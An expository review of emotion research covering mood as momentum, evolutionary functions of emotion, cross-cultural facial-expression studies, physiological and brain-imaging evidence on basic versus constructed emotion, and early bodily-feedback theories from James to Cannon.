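Learning about each reward separately is slow when many rewards change together. In good weather, for example, all the fruit trees in a valley may bear more. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood helps an animal catch up by keeping a running average of recent surprises, where a surprise is the reward minus what the animal expected. Their rules, in words, are:

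new mood = old mood + k × (surprise − old mood)

new expectation = old expectation + h × (reward + f × old mood − old expectation)

k and h determine how quickly mood and expectations change, and f determines how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. Suppose k and h are both 0.5, f is 1, and a monkey starts in a neutral mood. It expects 10 fruits from each of four trees but finds 14 every time.

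| Tree | Mood on arrival | What 14 fruits seem like | New expectation for that tree | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 13.75 | 3.75 |

Without mood, the monkey would expect only 12 fruits from each tree on its next visit, but mood makes its expectation for the fourth tree nearly correct after one visit.

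The same bias can also push the monkey's expectation too high. If the monkey returns to the fourth tree and finds 14 fruits again, its good mood makes the 14 fruits seem like 17.75, and its expectation rises to 15.75. On the next two visits, 14 fruits are a disappointment, and its mood falls below zero even though the tree is still producing well. Eldar and colleagues suggest that stronger cycles of this kind could contribute to bipolar disorder.

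Experiments support parts of this account. In a gambling task, people's happiness depended less on how much they had won than on whether they were doing better than expected, and a smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. Another experiment tested whether mood affects how people value later rewards. People played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the second set and losers preferred the first.

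That experiment confirms the bias but doesn't show that it is useful, because the wheel had no bearing on which machines were better. There is also evidence against the averaging rule, which gives recent surprises the most weight. In *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, Keren, Zheng and colleagues found that early events affected people's reported mood more strongly than later ones.

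### Function, side effect and feeling

Theorists can easily invent a purpose for an emotion after the fact. If people get angry over small harms, they can say that anger protects people's reputations, and if people don't, that restraint protects their friendships. Tooby and Cosmides try to avoid this by asking researchers to reconstruct an ancestral problem, work out what would have solved it, and then test each feature of the proposed solution. The lottery-ticket prediction meets this standard because the theory implied it in advance and it could have failed, whereas the explanation about firewood came only after the result. The reconstruction is the weakest step because nobody can observe the ancestral conditions. The review *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (2025) found that rival theories largely agree on the survival value of emotions, but evidence about their evolutionary history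 is still limited.

An effect can also be useful without being a function. The sound of the heart helps doctors diagnose disease, but hearts don't beat to make it. Tooby and Cosmides accept this distinction and suggest that the physical damage caused by stress is a by-product of the fight-or-flight response. The actress's angry face shows that anger can help in bargaining, not that it evolved for bargaining. By-products can also be common and influential, which weakens Eldar and colleagues' argument that moods must have given our ancestors an advantage because they are so common and influential.

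None of these functions clearly requires feeling. A smoke alarm interrupts people without feeling anything, and the plumber could commit herself to suing by signing a contract that obliges her to. The monkey's mood is only a number in an equation. Simon largely set feelings aside, and Tooby and Cosmides do not require them for emotion, because people can act as if they have an emotion that they deny feeling. At most, these arguments support a need for functional valence and for mechanisms of interruption, coordination and commitment. Feelings may be how human brains carry out these functions, or they may be a by-product.

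## Facial expressions across cultures and the theory of basic emotions

Basic emotion theory holds that people everywhere share a small set of distinct emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. This might be expected if emotions evolved to solve separate problems, such as escaping predators or bargaining with rivals. According to the theory, each emotion has its own triggers, bodily changes, facial expression and feeling. The American psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed in the early 1960s that inborn "affect programs" produce the expressions, and Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard tested his idea with photographs of faces.

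The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp made the related claim that mammals have seven emotional systems, including ones for fear, rage and play. He identified them by electrically stimulating the brains of rats and other mammals. His list leaves out disgust and surprise. His evidence doesn't depend on human faces, so these systems could exist even if human expressions varied a great deal.

The best-known evidence about humans comes from asking people what facial expressions mean. If expressions evolved as signals, people should also have evolved the ability to read them. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, note that Darwin had already tried both methods that researchers still debate. He asked people to describe photographs of expressions in their own words, and their answers varied widely. He also sent colleagues and missionaries questions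 that named the emotion in advance, such as whether shame makes people blush.

### The New Guinea studies

In the 1960s, Ekman and Izard each found that people in many literate countries chose the same emotion words for the same faces. Ekman (1993) recalls that Tomkins had advised both men without telling either about the other, so each had independently replicated the other's work. But their participants could have learned what the faces meant from films and magazines, so Ekman looked for people who had seen very few of either.

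In 1969, Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Wallace Friesen published results from the Fore of Papua New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo, who picked one of six emotion words for each photograph of a face. Two years later, Ekman and Friesen reported a simpler test with 189 adults and 130 children from more isolated Fore communities. Each participant heard a short story and pointed to the face that matched it, with adults choosing from three photographs and children from two. The sadness story was about someone whose child had died, and the fear story was about someone alone and unarmed in a house with a wild pig standing in the doorway. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results.

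| Emotion | Americans picking a word (1969) | Fore picking a word in their own language (1969) | Fore adults matching a story to a face (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97% | 82% | 86–100% |
| Anger | 69% | 50% | 82–87% |
| Disgust | 82% | 44% | 77–89% |
| Sadness | 73% | 56% picked "anger" instead | 69–87% |
| Surprise | 91% | 45% | 65–71% |
| Fear | 88% | 54% | 28–87% |

Guessing would give about 17% with six words and 33% with three photographs, so most of these figures are well above chance. The range for fear is wide because the result depended on the other photographs. Among adults, 87% picked the fearful face when the other faces showed sadness and disgust, but only 28% did when the other faces showed surprise and sadness. Children picked the fearful face at least 88% of the time, but they chose between only two photographs, and the other photograph for the fear story never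 showed surprise.

In 1975, Sorenson published further results from tests in which, by his account, people described the faces in their own words. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, note that these were the only early studies of isolated groups that gave participants no words or stories, and that they didn't find the universal pattern. But the records conflict on whether people used their own words. Sorenson's Sadong sample has the same size and errors as the one in the 1969 paper, which describes participants choosing from a list, and Ekman later denied using free labeling. Sorenson also warned that translators, in talking with participants, may have led them toward the expected answers.

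### How a short list raises agreement

A list of answers helps people who have only a rough idea of what a face means. Suppose that 24% of a group would call a gasping face "afraid" without prompting, while the rest can tell only that the person feels bad and is agitated. If everyone has to choose among happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad, the rest can narrow the list to afraid, angry and disgusted. If they then guess, about a third of them will be right, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings agreement to 49%. If everyone instead has to pick which of two faces is afraid, a gasping one or a smiling one, the whole group will be right.

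People can also work by elimination, matching the words they haven't used yet to the faces they find hardest. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues cite evidence that choosing from a list can make even invented emotions and made-up vocal sounds look universal. Stories give people further clues. A Fore listener who had never thought of the gasping face as a sign of fear could still have worked out from the story how a person might look when a wild pig is at the door.

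But a list can't explain all the agreement. According to Ekman, Izard found that people in different countries still agreed on most emotions when they used their own words. The Hadza study found that Americans also agree well without a list.

### Himba, Hadza and Trobriand Islanders

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues tested the effect of emotion words directly. They gave 36 photographs to 54 Himba, who herd goats and cattle in northwestern Namibia, and to 67 people at a science museum in Boston. The photographs showed six African Americans, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. Some participants sorted the photographs into piles by the feeling they saw in each face, without help, while others first heard the names of the six categories and were then reminded of them regularly.

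Without the words, the Himba did not sort the faces into the six expected piles, and the Americans came closer to doing so. With the words, both groups moved toward the expected pattern, although large differences remained. When asked what was in their piles, Americans used an average of 4.45 words for specific emotions and the Himba used 0.81. The Himba often named behavior instead, such as laughing or looking. They may still have recognized the emotion, since someone who describes a face as "crying" may understand that the person is sad.

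The Hadza of northern Tanzania hunt with bows and gather much of their food in a landscape like the one where early humans lived. Their way of life makes them a good group for testing claims about how expressions evolved, though Gendron and colleagues stress that they are a modern people and not a model of the Stone Age. When 43 Hadza adults described six posed faces in their own words, they gave the expected emotion or a synonym 24% of the time, compared with 73% for Americans. Hadza who had no schooling and spoke little Swahili did so 25% of the time.

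Part of the gap comes from how people talk about faces. The Hadza mentioned a mental state in only 70% of their answers, while the Americans did in 97%. But even when the Hadza mentioned one, they gave the expected emotion only about a third of the time.

In *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues gave an easier task to 68 children and adolescents from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Two of the researchers had lived on the islands for months and learned the language, so they didn't need a translator. Each child heard one emotion word and pointed to one of six faces. A group of Spanish children did the same task.

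| Word | Trobrianders who chose the predicted face | Spaniards who did |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 58% | 100% |
| Sadness | 46% | 98% |
| Fear | 31% | 93% |
| Disgust | 25% | 83% |
| Anger | 7% | 91% |

The Trobrianders' answers still followed a clear pattern. Valence accounted for 67% of it and arousal for another 30%, so they could tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones and agitated faces from calm ones, much as the Spaniards could. The researchers also tested children on Matemo Island in Mozambique, who matched smiles to happiness 56% of the time and did no better with video clips than with photographs.

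Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, found to their surprise that 69% of a group of Trobriand adolescents chose the wide-eyed gasping face as the threatening one. They then asked 58 other Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. 78% of the Trobrianders chose the gasping face, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47%). The researchers compare the result to Maori war dances, in which performers make a similar face and stick out their tongues to frighten their audience.

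The psychologist Disa Sauter answered, in an article by Suttie (2017), that the Trobriand findings may not be very consistent. The figures partly support her, since 30% of Trobrianders chose the gasping face for "anger" in one study and 56% did in the other. Both studies also used photographs of white Westerners, which would have helped the Spaniards because people tend to read expressions better on members of their own group.

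### Reactions to thousands of videos

Posed photographs don't reveal what people's faces do when they feel something. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and other scenes. Most participants lived in North America, Europe or Japan. They chose from 34 words to report what they felt, and human raters and a neural network described their facial expressions. The researchers then tested how well the expressions predicted the feelings each video aroused.

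One person's facial expressions were only weakly correlated with what people in the same country felt on average. The correlation was 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan (1 would be a perfect match). Averaging many people's expressions raised it to 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, because individual quirks cancel out. The formula that linked American expressions to feelings initially had a correlation of just 0.01 when applied to Japanese faces. This rose to 0.67 once the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country moved their faces. Expressions of joy and disgust, for example, were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan.

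Cowen and colleagues conclude that expressions mean much the same thing in these countries but differ in intensity. Their data are good evidence of similarity between Japan and the West, but not of universality, since all the participants had internet access and only 61 were Japanese. Participants were also told to react in a way that would let others understand their feelings, so the recordings were partly performances. Cowen worked at Hume AI, which has a commercial interest in software that reads expressions.

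The results also conflict with the older form of basic emotion theory. Facial expressions differed across 12 kinds of feeling rather than six, and these blended into each other. Sadness and anger, which Ekman counted as separate basic emotions, shared a single kind of expression. Cowen and colleagues reject the idea that each emotion has one facial expression that reliably identifies it.

### Making a face and reading one

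Producing an expression and recognizing one are different abilities. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) mentions patients with damage to one part of the right frontal lobe who can no longer put emotion into their voices spontaneously but can still hear it in other people's. Patients with damage further back in the right hemisphere can have the opposite problem. People in one culture could likewise make the same expression as people elsewhere but describe it differently, so the Hadza's answers don't establish how their own faces express emotion.

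Ekman also studied how people in New Guinea produce facial expressions. He asked them to show how they would look if, for example, their child had just died or they had stepped on a smelly dead pig, and Americans could often identify the emotion. But people asked to pose may show what they think others will understand.

In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely universal, while posed ones vary more across cultures. All four studies that used only posed expressions found cultural differences. Eight of the 14 that used only spontaneous expressions also found differences, but most of these were in how often or how strongly people showed an expression.

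In some of the spontaneous cases, people from different cultures first react alike, and culture then affects what they show. At the 2004 Olympics, athletes from many countries made similar faces when they won or lost a match. Within a few seconds, those from collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group, tended to mask their reactions more than those from individualistic ones. In an earlier experiment, Japanese students watching stressful films smiled to cover their distress when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while American students did not. Basic emotion theorists can explain such variation by rules about when to show an emotion, and still hold that the underlying expressions are shared.

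Studies of infants are harder for the theory to accommodate. Researchers gently held the arms of 11-month-old American, Chinese and Japanese babies to make them angry, and showed them a growling toy gorilla to frighten them. Babies from the three countries reacted with similar facial expressions. However, one report found no clear relation between the two emotions and particular facial configurations. Basic emotion theory requires expressions to be both similar across cultures and specific to each emotion.

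### How much agreement is enough?

Defenders of the theory can accept cultural variation because universality can be a matter of degree. When Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins tested people in Burkina Faso, 47.5% of the answers matched the prediction. That is nearly four times the 12.5% expected from guessing, but well below the 70% to 90% that other researchers have proposed as a standard. The theory itself includes no predicted level of agreement. In Suttie's article, Tracy argues that something about expressions must be universal because so many studies have found some agreement. Critics can accept this, but they suspect that the universal part is mostly valence and arousal.

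*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (Gosetti and Jack, 2026) describes evidence for a position between the two. Western Europeans and East Asians watched random computer-generated facial movements and judged which emotion, if any, each one showed. From these judgments, the researchers worked out what each person expected more than 60 emotions to look like. The two cultures shared four patterns of movement, which mainly represented valence and arousal, and each culture added its own "accents". For example, both groups expected rage to include a wrinkled nose and bared teeth, but Western Europeans also expected a scowl, and East Asians an open mouth. This method measures expectations, so it can't establish how enraged people actually look.

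Expressions may also signal what someone intends to do. On this view, a pout is a request for help, whether or not the person is sad, and the Trobriand gasp is a warning. Nikolic and colleagues accept that expressions can convey both intentions and inner states. That would explain why an angry Trobriander and a frightened Spaniard might make the same face, but it weakens the claim that fear has its own expression.

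Posed photographs are weak evidence for either side. Crivelli and colleagues accept that using a few still pictures of Westerners may have understated how well the Trobrianders read faces. Such pictures may also have exaggerated agreement elsewhere, because a posed face can be a conventional symbol, like a theater mask, that people recognize even if they rarely see anyone make that face.

Even if everyone agreed on which emotion each photographed face shows, that would not prove that people make those faces when they feel those emotions, or that each emotion has its own mechanism in the body or brain. Everyone might agree that a smile means happiness, but Ekman (1999) reports in *Facial expressions* that only one of several types of smile goes with enjoyment. Disagreement wouldn't refute the theory of basic emotions either, because fear could have the same cause and the same effect on choice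 everywhere even if people learned different ways of showing it.

The argument that anger makes threats believable also does not depend on a universal angry face, because the builder could have learned to recognize the plumber's anger by living in the same town.

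## Brain and body measurements and the theory of constructed emotion

People can pose, hide or exaggerate a facial expression, but they have much less control over their blood pressure or brain activity. Measurements of the body and brain therefore offer a more direct test of whether fear and anger are distinct kinds of state. If fear and anger are distinct, episodes of fear should share some pattern that episodes of anger lack.

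The pattern has to be consistent and specific. It is consistent if it appears in nearly every episode of fear, whoever is afraid and whatever frightened them, and specific if it doesn't appear in other emotions. A racing heart may be a fairly consistent sign of fear, but it isn't specific, because hearts also race when people are angry, joyful or climbing stairs. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands et al., 2018) compares a pattern that meets both conditions to a fingerprint, which varies a little from one print to the next but still identifies one person.

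### Heart rate, sweat and blood pressure

The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler argued that emotions should have distinct bodily patterns because they have different goals, each of which needs its own preparation. Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, adds that such preparation occurs even in experimentally paralyzed animals, so it can't be only a by-product of movement. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued from the same link between body and action that an emotion should not be expected to have one distinct bodily pattern, because an angry person may shout, cry, freeze or smile, and each of these makes different demands on the heart and lungs.

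Kreibig reviewed 134 publications and found considerable specificity in bodily responses if researchers divide emotions into subtypes. Disgust at contamination, for example, seemed to have a different bodily pattern from disgust at mutilation. Siegel and colleagues, who include Barrett, object that Kreibig recorded the most common response without giving more weight to larger studies. They also question whether the subtypes are still forms of one emotion. If the two kinds of disgust have different bodily patterns, then no single pattern identifies disgust as a whole.

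Siegel and colleagues pooled 739 results from about 200 laboratory studies of healthy adults. Each result was how much a measure such as heart rate or sweating changed from a resting baseline during anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral task. On average, 59% of the measures rose, but the pattern of averages did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

The results for a single emotion also varied widely. The researchers measured this with a statistic called I², the percentage of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. If chance alone would produce a variation of 10 and the actual variation is 20, I² is 50%. I² was at least 30% for more than half of the averages. The table shows this variation in six of the studies, which measured heart rate and diastolic blood pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) in both anger and fear. Zero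 means no change from rest.

| Year of study | Heart rate, anger | Heart rate, fear | Blood pressure, anger | Blood pressure, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1980 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 1992 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1996 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 2003 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 2010 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Heart rate doesn't distinguish anger from fear. Blood pressure is more useful, since it rose more in anger in five of the six studies. Stemmler's own meta-analysis also found considerable differences between the two emotions. But a blood pressure rise of about 0.35 could come from either, and in one 2001 study blood pressure fell slightly during anger. Anger and fear can therefore differ on average without either having a bodily fingerprint.

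Defenders of fingerprints can blame the variation on the experiments. A film clip in a laboratory may be too weak to produce real fear, and some people suppress what they feel. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of arousing the emotion, such as films or imagined scenes, didn't explain much of the variation. Their own explanation is that the variation serves a purpose, because the body adjusts to whatever action the situation calls for. They couldn't test this, since few of the studies had varied the situation in enough detail.

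Some evidence points the other way. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, researchers showed older adults video clips meant to arouse five emotions and looked for recurring bodily states without using the emotion labels. The states still occurred more often during some clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the difference.

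### Brain scans

Brain imaging led to a similar dispute. For decades, researchers tried to match each emotion to a brain region, such as fear to the amygdala and disgust to the insula. In 2012, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues compared the regions active in imaging studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness from 1990 to 2007. *The embodied brain* reports that every region that responded to one of these emotions also responded to at least one other.

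Other meta-analyses, using partly the same studies, found distinct though overlapping patterns of activity for the basic emotions. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* notes that basic emotion researchers have since given up looking for a single region per emotion. They can still look for a distinctive combination of regions, even if each region is also active in other emotions. Adjacent groups of neurons for fear and anger could also look like one active region in a scan, because the smallest unit of a typical brain image contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

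### What a classifier finds

To look for combinations, researchers use classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort new measurements into categories. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar trained classifiers on bodily responses and later on brain scans, and identified people's emotional states more often than chance. Heini Saarimäki and colleagues (2016) did the same with brain scans for six basic emotions, which they aroused with short films or by asking people to imagine scenes. A classifier trained on scans from one method also worked on scans from the other, so it is unlikely that it was just detecting what was on the screen. It also worked on people whose scans were not used in training.

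*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* applied a classifier to the results of whole studies. About two-thirds of the time, the classifier identified which of five emotions a study had aroused, compared with 20% for guessing. The information it used was spread across brain networks that also handle processes such as attention and memory.

A classifier can succeed even if emotions have no fingerprints, so these successes don't prove that fingerprints exist. Suppose that every angry person in an experiment shows exactly one of three changes, equally often: a fast heart, high blood pressure or a hot face. Every frightened person shows exactly one of three others: sweaty palms, cold hands or fast breathing. A program can tell the two groups apart perfectly by checking which list a person's change is on, even though two angry people may have no bodily change in common.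 The average for anger is a third of each change on its list, but no angry person is in that state. Siegel and colleagues compare such averages to the average middle-class American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014.

The example doesn't entirely favor the critics of basic emotion theory. The difference the program found between anger and fear is real within the experiment, and is more than a habit of naming. A stronger reason for caution is that such differences may depend on the experiment. Two research teams used the same music and films, and both could classify emotions from bodily responses, but Siegel and colleagues point out that the two teams' patterns did not match.

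The choice of material can also make emotions look more separate than they are. According to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, researchers usually pick films or stories that they expect to evoke typical cases of each emotion and keep the categories distinct. The paper compares this approach with programs that group the data without labels, and the resulting groups mostly did not match the emotion categories.

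Results can also depend on the method of analysis. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) reanalyzed data from a study that had linked brain patterns to 34 emotion categories. The researchers made fewer assumptions about what instances of a category share, and they found large differences between individuals rather than the original links. Barrett was one of the researchers, so a replication by a team with no stake in her theory would be valuable.

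### Fear without an amygdala

A rare genetic disease destroyed both amygdalae of a woman known as SM. Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a haunted house and to a pet shop full of snakes and spiders, and showed her frightening films. She reported no fear, and she was so curious about the snakes that she kept asking to touch the dangerous ones.

In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues asked SM to breathe in air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. She panicked and cried for help. Two other patients with similar damage also panicked, compared with three of 12 people without it. One explanation is that the amygdala helps people recognize threats they see or hear, whereas carbon dioxide acts directly on chemical sensors elsewhere in the brain.

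The result rules out the idea that all fear comes from the amygdala, but not basic emotion theory, since fear could depend on a wider circuit that can be activated in several ways. Someone could also call SM's reaction panic and reserve "fear" for the response to snakes, but that would split the category, as Kreibig's subtypes do. SM herself was also surprised to feel what she recognized as fear.

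In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience in humans and mice* (2025), Isaac Kauvar and colleagues looked for what emotional responses have in common across species. They blew puffs of air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In both species, a signal spread across the brain within a fraction of a second, and a slower pattern of activity then persisted.

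The researchers next gave both species ketamine, an anesthetic, at a dose that left them awake. The drug cut short the persistent activity but left the first fast signal intact. People and mice still blinked at each puff, but they did not keep their eyes protectively closed as much, and the patients found the puffs less unpleasant. This suggests that the persistent activity helps cause the emotional response.

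Kauvar and colleagues found a consistent response to air puffs, but this result can't show that the response is specific to one emotion. The same lasting activity might follow an insult or a loss. The finding suggests that humans and mice share some mechanisms for unpleasant states, and most constructionists already accept that other mammals have affect.

### Russell's circle

Constructionists need to explain how people get from a general unpleasant state to a specific emotion such as anger. They usually begin with Russell's core affect. In 1980, Russell found that emotion words fall roughly into a circle when people arrange them by similarity. Valence runs from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. Excitement is at the upper right, calm at the lower right, gloom at the lower left and distress at the upper left.

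The distance from the center represents how intense a state is, and the angle represents what kind of state it is. Measuring the angle counterclockwise from the pleasant end:

valence = intensity × cosine of the angle

arousal = intensity × sine of the angle

Distress at 135° on the circle with an intensity of 10 has a valence of about −7 and an arousal of about +7. Excitement of the same intensity, at 45°, has the same arousal but a valence of about +7. Fear and anger both lie close to distress, but Siegel and colleagues stress that no constructionist theory claims valence and arousal are enough to tell all emotions apart.

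### How the brain constructs an emotion

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion starts from the premise that the brain's main task is to keep the body supplied with what it needs, and that it does this better by anticipating needs than by waiting for them to arise. This anticipatory regulation is called allostasis.

A man is about to give a speech at his sister's wedding. His brain draws on similar past occasions, such as job interviews and school plays, and predicts that he will soon need more energy. It therefore raises his heart rate and blood pressure before he stands. It also predicts how these changes will feel. Signals then arrive from his heart, his stomach and the room, and his brain corrects its predictions where they were wrong.

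The past occasions that his brain draws on serve as a concept. If they are mostly times when he was afraid of looking foolish, his pounding heart is part of an episode of fear, and he may cut the speech short. If they are mostly times when he was eager to perform, the same pounding heart is part of an episode of excitement, and he may add a joke. In the theory, the concept has already influenced how his body prepared and what he is inclined to do by the time he names the state.

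Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, illustrate such concepts with a dandelion. The same plant is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet. Foods are alike in what people do with them, and Barrett thinks something similar is true of episodes of anger, which may share a goal, such as overcoming an obstacle, without sharing a bodily state.

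The role of core affect in the theory has changed. In Barrett's 2006 version, a person first had an affective feeling and then made it into an emotion by categorizing it. Barrett and Lida now reject this order. They describe valence and arousal as features that the brain computes while it makes sense of the situation, rather than as the raw material of emotion. Many summaries of the theory still describe the older version.

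There is evidence for some parts of the theory. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* cites brain scans in which the regions that Barrett's group assigns to sensing and regulating the body form a connected network, part of which also appears in macaques. But this doesn't show that the network makes emotions in the way the theory describes. The same review mentions an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have words in Japanese, Thai or German but not in English. The theory gives words an important role in learning emotions, but the adults learned the categories equally well with or without the words as labels. The reviewers knew of no study that had tested the theory on infants.

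### What would count against it

The clearest evidence against the theory would be a bodily or neural pattern that appears in most episodes of fear, across people and situations, and rarely in anything else. Northeastern University's *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent* tested this directly by comparing statistical models that assumed the same link between feeling afraid and bodily response for everyone with models that let the link vary. It found that the link depended on the person and the situation. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* checked eight predictions against brain scans of people experiencing anger, sadness and happiness. The scans mostly showed activity that the emotions shared and patterns specific to individuals.

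Failing to find a pattern is weak evidence for any particular alternative, though. Siegel and colleagues set out the predictions of both sides, and their own are compatible with many results. On their view, an emotion may or may not change a given bodily measure on average, and it may have no unique pattern or one that is only a statistical summary. Their only firm prediction is that episodes of the same emotion will vary widely, which a theorist who simply thought that emotions are messy would also expect.

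The theory also makes a claim that is easier to disprove, which is that bodily responses vary because the body adjusts to the coming action. If so, people who are angry and about to shout should physically resemble people who are afraid and about to shout more than they resemble people who are angry and sitting still. If angry people resembled each other whatever they were about to do, that would be strong evidence against Barrett's account. Changing people's concepts should also change how their bodies prepare, not just what they report. Researchers can run both tests without first agreeing on what an emotion is.

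### The exchange of 2025

In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, Karlijn van Heijst, Mariska Kret and Annemie Ploeger tried to end the dispute by dividing the subject between the two theories. They define an emotion as a regulatory bodily response, triggered by an outside event, that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mind's representation of that response. On these definitions, basic emotion theorists explain emotions and how they evolved, while Barrett explains feelings and how the brain produces them.

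In one of their example experiments, people saw happy or angry faces for 30 milliseconds, followed immediately by neutral ones. They did not consciously see the first faces, but their facial muscles responded differently to the two kinds. A bodily reaction can therefore occur without awareness of its cause, which gives the distinction some support, but the experiment doesn't show that the reaction was a complete episode of anger or joy.

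Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) reject the proposal in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, saying that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory. They argue that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they rest on incompatible assumptions and need different methods of evaluation.

The proposers, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), replied in the same journal issue with *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They decline to argue about which theory is right and say the division between the camps puts off young researchers. They agree that feeling is tied to emotion but argue that an emotion can occur without a feeling. They partly accept Barrett's warning against applying human emotion categories to chimpanzees, but still recommend comparing particular behaviors across species. For example, many primates, including humans,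 draw back their lips to appease an aggressor, so that movement may have a shared function even though people smile for many other reasons.

Barrett and colleagues are right that the proposed division doesn't work. Their theory makes claims about heart rate and blood pressure as well as feelings; otherwise the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues would have no bearing on it. The original review acknowledges that the theory covers physiological states. But the same meta-analysis, of which Barrett was a senior author, tested the predictions of both theories on one set of data, so it is hard to believe that the theories need entirely different methods of evaluation.

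The proposal by van Heijst and colleagues is useful in practice because researchers who report what they measured, such as a rise in blood pressure or an answer on a questionnaire, can compare results without first agreeing on which of these is the emotion. But it does not resolve the central disagreement, because the two sides still expect the blood pressure readings to show different things.

### One cause of behavior or many

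Researchers who study choice need to know whether "fear" names one cause of behavior or many. Suppose an experiment finds that people who are afraid of spiders avoid risky bets. Investors who are afraid of a crash should avoid them too if all fear has the same mechanism, but the result may not apply to them if fear has several. SM is an extreme case. She reached for snakes in a pet shop but tried to escape from a mask in the laboratory, so someone who had seen her only in the shop would have wrongly predicted her reaction to the mask.

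Given the measurements so far, fear is unlikely to have a single bodily cause that autonomic recordings or brain scans can detect. It could still have a single mechanism at a finer scale, such as a small group of neurons.

Fear could also help predict choices even if it has no single mechanism. Money can be coins, notes or an entry in a bank's computer, and economists can still predict what people will do when they have more of it. If episodes of fear share an appraisal of danger and a tendency to avoid it, they may affect choices in similar ways despite their physical differences. Researchers can test this by frightening people in several ways and giving them all the same decision.

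## Experiments on bodily feedback and feeling

A pounding heart could be part of what makes fear feel the way it does, even if no bodily pattern identifies fear. In 1884, William James went much further. He claimed that seeing a bear sets off the bodily reaction directly, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion" (quoted in the review *Understanding Emotions*). People usually suppose instead that they run from the bear because they feel afraid. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later, with more emphasis on the blood vessels.

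James supported his claim with a thought experiment in which a furious person loses the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the urge to hit someone. He thought only a cold judgment that somebody deserves punishment would remain. A critic can reply that something else remains when she imagines this. Experiments that change the body's signals to the brain offer a better test.

### Cannon's objections

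The physiologist Walter Cannon attacked the theory in 1927. One of his objections was that the internal organs can take several seconds to react, and people often feel an emotion sooner. He also argued that bodily responses are too alike to explain the differences between emotions, because the heart races in fear, rage and fever. The later comparisons of anger and fear support him on heart rate, but less so on blood pressure.

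Cannon's third objection was that emotion doesn't need these bodily responses. He removed the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart and widens the pupils, from cats, and their emotional behavior did not change, as Hohmann (1966) recounts in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*. But James's claim was about feeling, and a cat's hissing doesn't show what the cat feels. Cannon's objections also mostly concern the internal organs, while James included the muscles of the face and limbs, which react in a fraction of a second.

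### Adrenaline and an actor

Cannon also pointed out that producing the bodily changes artificially does not produce the emotion. In 1924, the Spanish doctor Gregorio Marañón reported injecting adrenaline into 210 patients. Most noticed only physical effects, and many of the others said they felt "as if" they were afraid.

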